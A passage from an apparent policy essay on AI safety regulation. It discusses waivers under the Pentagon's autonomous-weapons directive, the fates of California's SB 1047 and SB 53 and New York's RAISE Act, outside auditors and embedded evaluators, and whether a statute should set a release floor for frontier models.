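Memo 25-21 does not cover AI in national security systems, and it exempts intelligence agencies from its minimum practices. It refers agencies to the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 for autonomous weapons. The 2023 version of the directive requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review certain weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. Some types are exempt from this review, including certain systems that defend bases and ships under human supervision.

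The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but can't waive the legal review. The legal review is therefore a small floor within a larger process that can be waived. Allowing the waiver is defensible in a war, when a delay could kill more people than a mistake. But the argument for precommitment rests on the expectation that people judge worst when rushed, and a weapon rushed into use may be the one that most needs a second look. The directive would be stronger if every urgent waiver expired on a fixed date and senior officials had to complete the skipped review by then.

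### US states: two release bans that never took effect

Legislators in two states have passed a true release floor for frontier models. California's SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a large model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling mass casualties or comparable harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because it applied only to the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

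New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025 as part of the RAISE Act. The bill would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to change it. The amendments, completed in March 2026, dropped the ban and replaced much of the text with disclosure rules modelled on a newer Californian law. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

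New York's ban allowed no waivers, but it also set no numerical threshold, so developers would have decided for themselves what was unreasonable. A court might have disagreed only after a disaster. The ban's main advantage over a disclosure law was that the attorney general could have challenged a dangerous release even if the developer had followed all its own procedures.

California's newer law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It requires a large developer to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, but it doesn't forbid the release of a dangerous model. The developer must also report serious safety incidents to the state and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

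SB 53 can still create a floor indirectly, because breaking a published framework is now illegal. If a company's framework forbids release until a model passes a certain test, the attorney general can penalise a release that skips it. This partly solves Schelling's problem with promises to oneself, since someone else can now enforce the promise. But it also gives companies a reason to promise less. A company may keep its more ambitious rules in a different document, as Calvin's complaint about Anthropic's separate legal framework suggests.

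The law also gives a developer that materially changes its framework 30 days to publish the new version and explain it. The developer could therefore relax a requirement, release a model the next day and publish the change weeks later. If amendments instead took effect 30 days after publication, outsiders would have time to object and developers would have no more paperwork.

Penalties are also small, at no more than $1 million per violation. If waiting for a safeguard would cost a company $5 million, it could save money by paying the fine instead, in effect buying a waiver. Damage to its reputation may deter it more than the fine. By comparison, the EU's maximum fine for a banned practice is 7% of turnover, or $1.4 billion for a company with a turnover of $20 billion.

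### Auditors and embedded evaluators

Disclosure is more useful if someone checks it. Illinois' SB 315 adds outside audits, and California passed laws on AI auditors in 2026. An audit can show whether a company followed its framework, but it doesn't by itself forbid any release. If the framework lets executives accept any residual risk, a company can pass the audit and still launch a dangerous model.

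If an auditor must sign before each launch, the auditor can block it, whereas a yearly audit may come after several launches. But an auditor with that power faces more pressure. If the company chooses and pays the auditor, a strict one could lose the client, so a regulator should assign the auditor or at least approve the choice.

The federal government has relied on voluntary agreements. In September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The Associated Press called it an accord to "self-police", and nobody can enforce it in court. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) describes another new process that could influence how companies develop and use advanced AI, but many of its details are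 confidential. Some secrecy is sensible when the details could help attackers, but the public can't tell whether officials have waived a requirement it can't see.

Amodei committed Anthropic to taking in outside evaluators that same month, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators who work inside a company can spot a weak test while there is still time to fix it, which an annual auditor usually can't. But their position depends on the company's continued consent. A law could protect them by giving them a right to the evidence, a direct line to the regulator, and a short period in which the company may not launch if they object in writing.

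### Should a statute set the floor?

The best argument for a statutory floor is that it binds rivals at the same time. Suppose two developers could each spend two more months testing a model. If only one skips the extra tests, it takes $100 million of business from the other. If both skip them, neither gains on the other, and the public faces two less thoroughly tested models. Each company has a reason to skip the tests regardless of what the other does, although both might prefer a rule that made them wait, which a law can provide. Such a law would also remove the main reason that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have given for making some of their safeguards depend on what competitors do.

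A statute also moves the decision away from the people who profit from the launch. Regulators' pay doesn't depend on a product launching on time, and they can count harm to outsiders that a company would never have to pay for. They can still be wrong or give in to pressure, as the Davis-Besse nuclear case showed.

But a mistake in a law affects everyone. An overly strict test at one hospital blocks safe agents only there, whereas a law requiring the same test would block them everywhere and leave no hospital able to show that a better test works. Lawmakers can avoid such errors by using a general standard like "unreasonable risk", but then developers won't know in advance what they have to do.

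The EU's postponement supports another objection, that legislators can write requirements faster than anyone can develop tests for them. Amending a bad law may take years. A regulator could update technical limits more quickly, as nuclear regulators do when they decide what "adequate protection" requires, but it would need staff who understand the newest models, and those people could earn far more at the companies they would be regulating.

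A national floor may also push development to places without one. The risk is smaller when the law applies to every product sold in a large market, as the AI Act does, because few companies would give up Europe to avoid a test. It is larger for a floor on training or internal use, since a developer can move that work abroad and keep its customers.

These objections apply most strongly to a long statute full of numerical limits, and less to a few requirements that are already practical, such as working shutdown controls, secure logs, protection for model weights, and completed dangerous-capability tests that an outsider can inspect. The legislature could make these compulsory and let a regulator set and revise the pass marks after public notice.

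Such a law would still need an emergency exception. Article 46 and the EU's rules for police facial recognition are better models for it than Memo 25-21, because both leave the decision to an authority outside the team that wants to use the system. The exception should last for a fixed period and should never waive the requirement that the developer be able to switch the system off.
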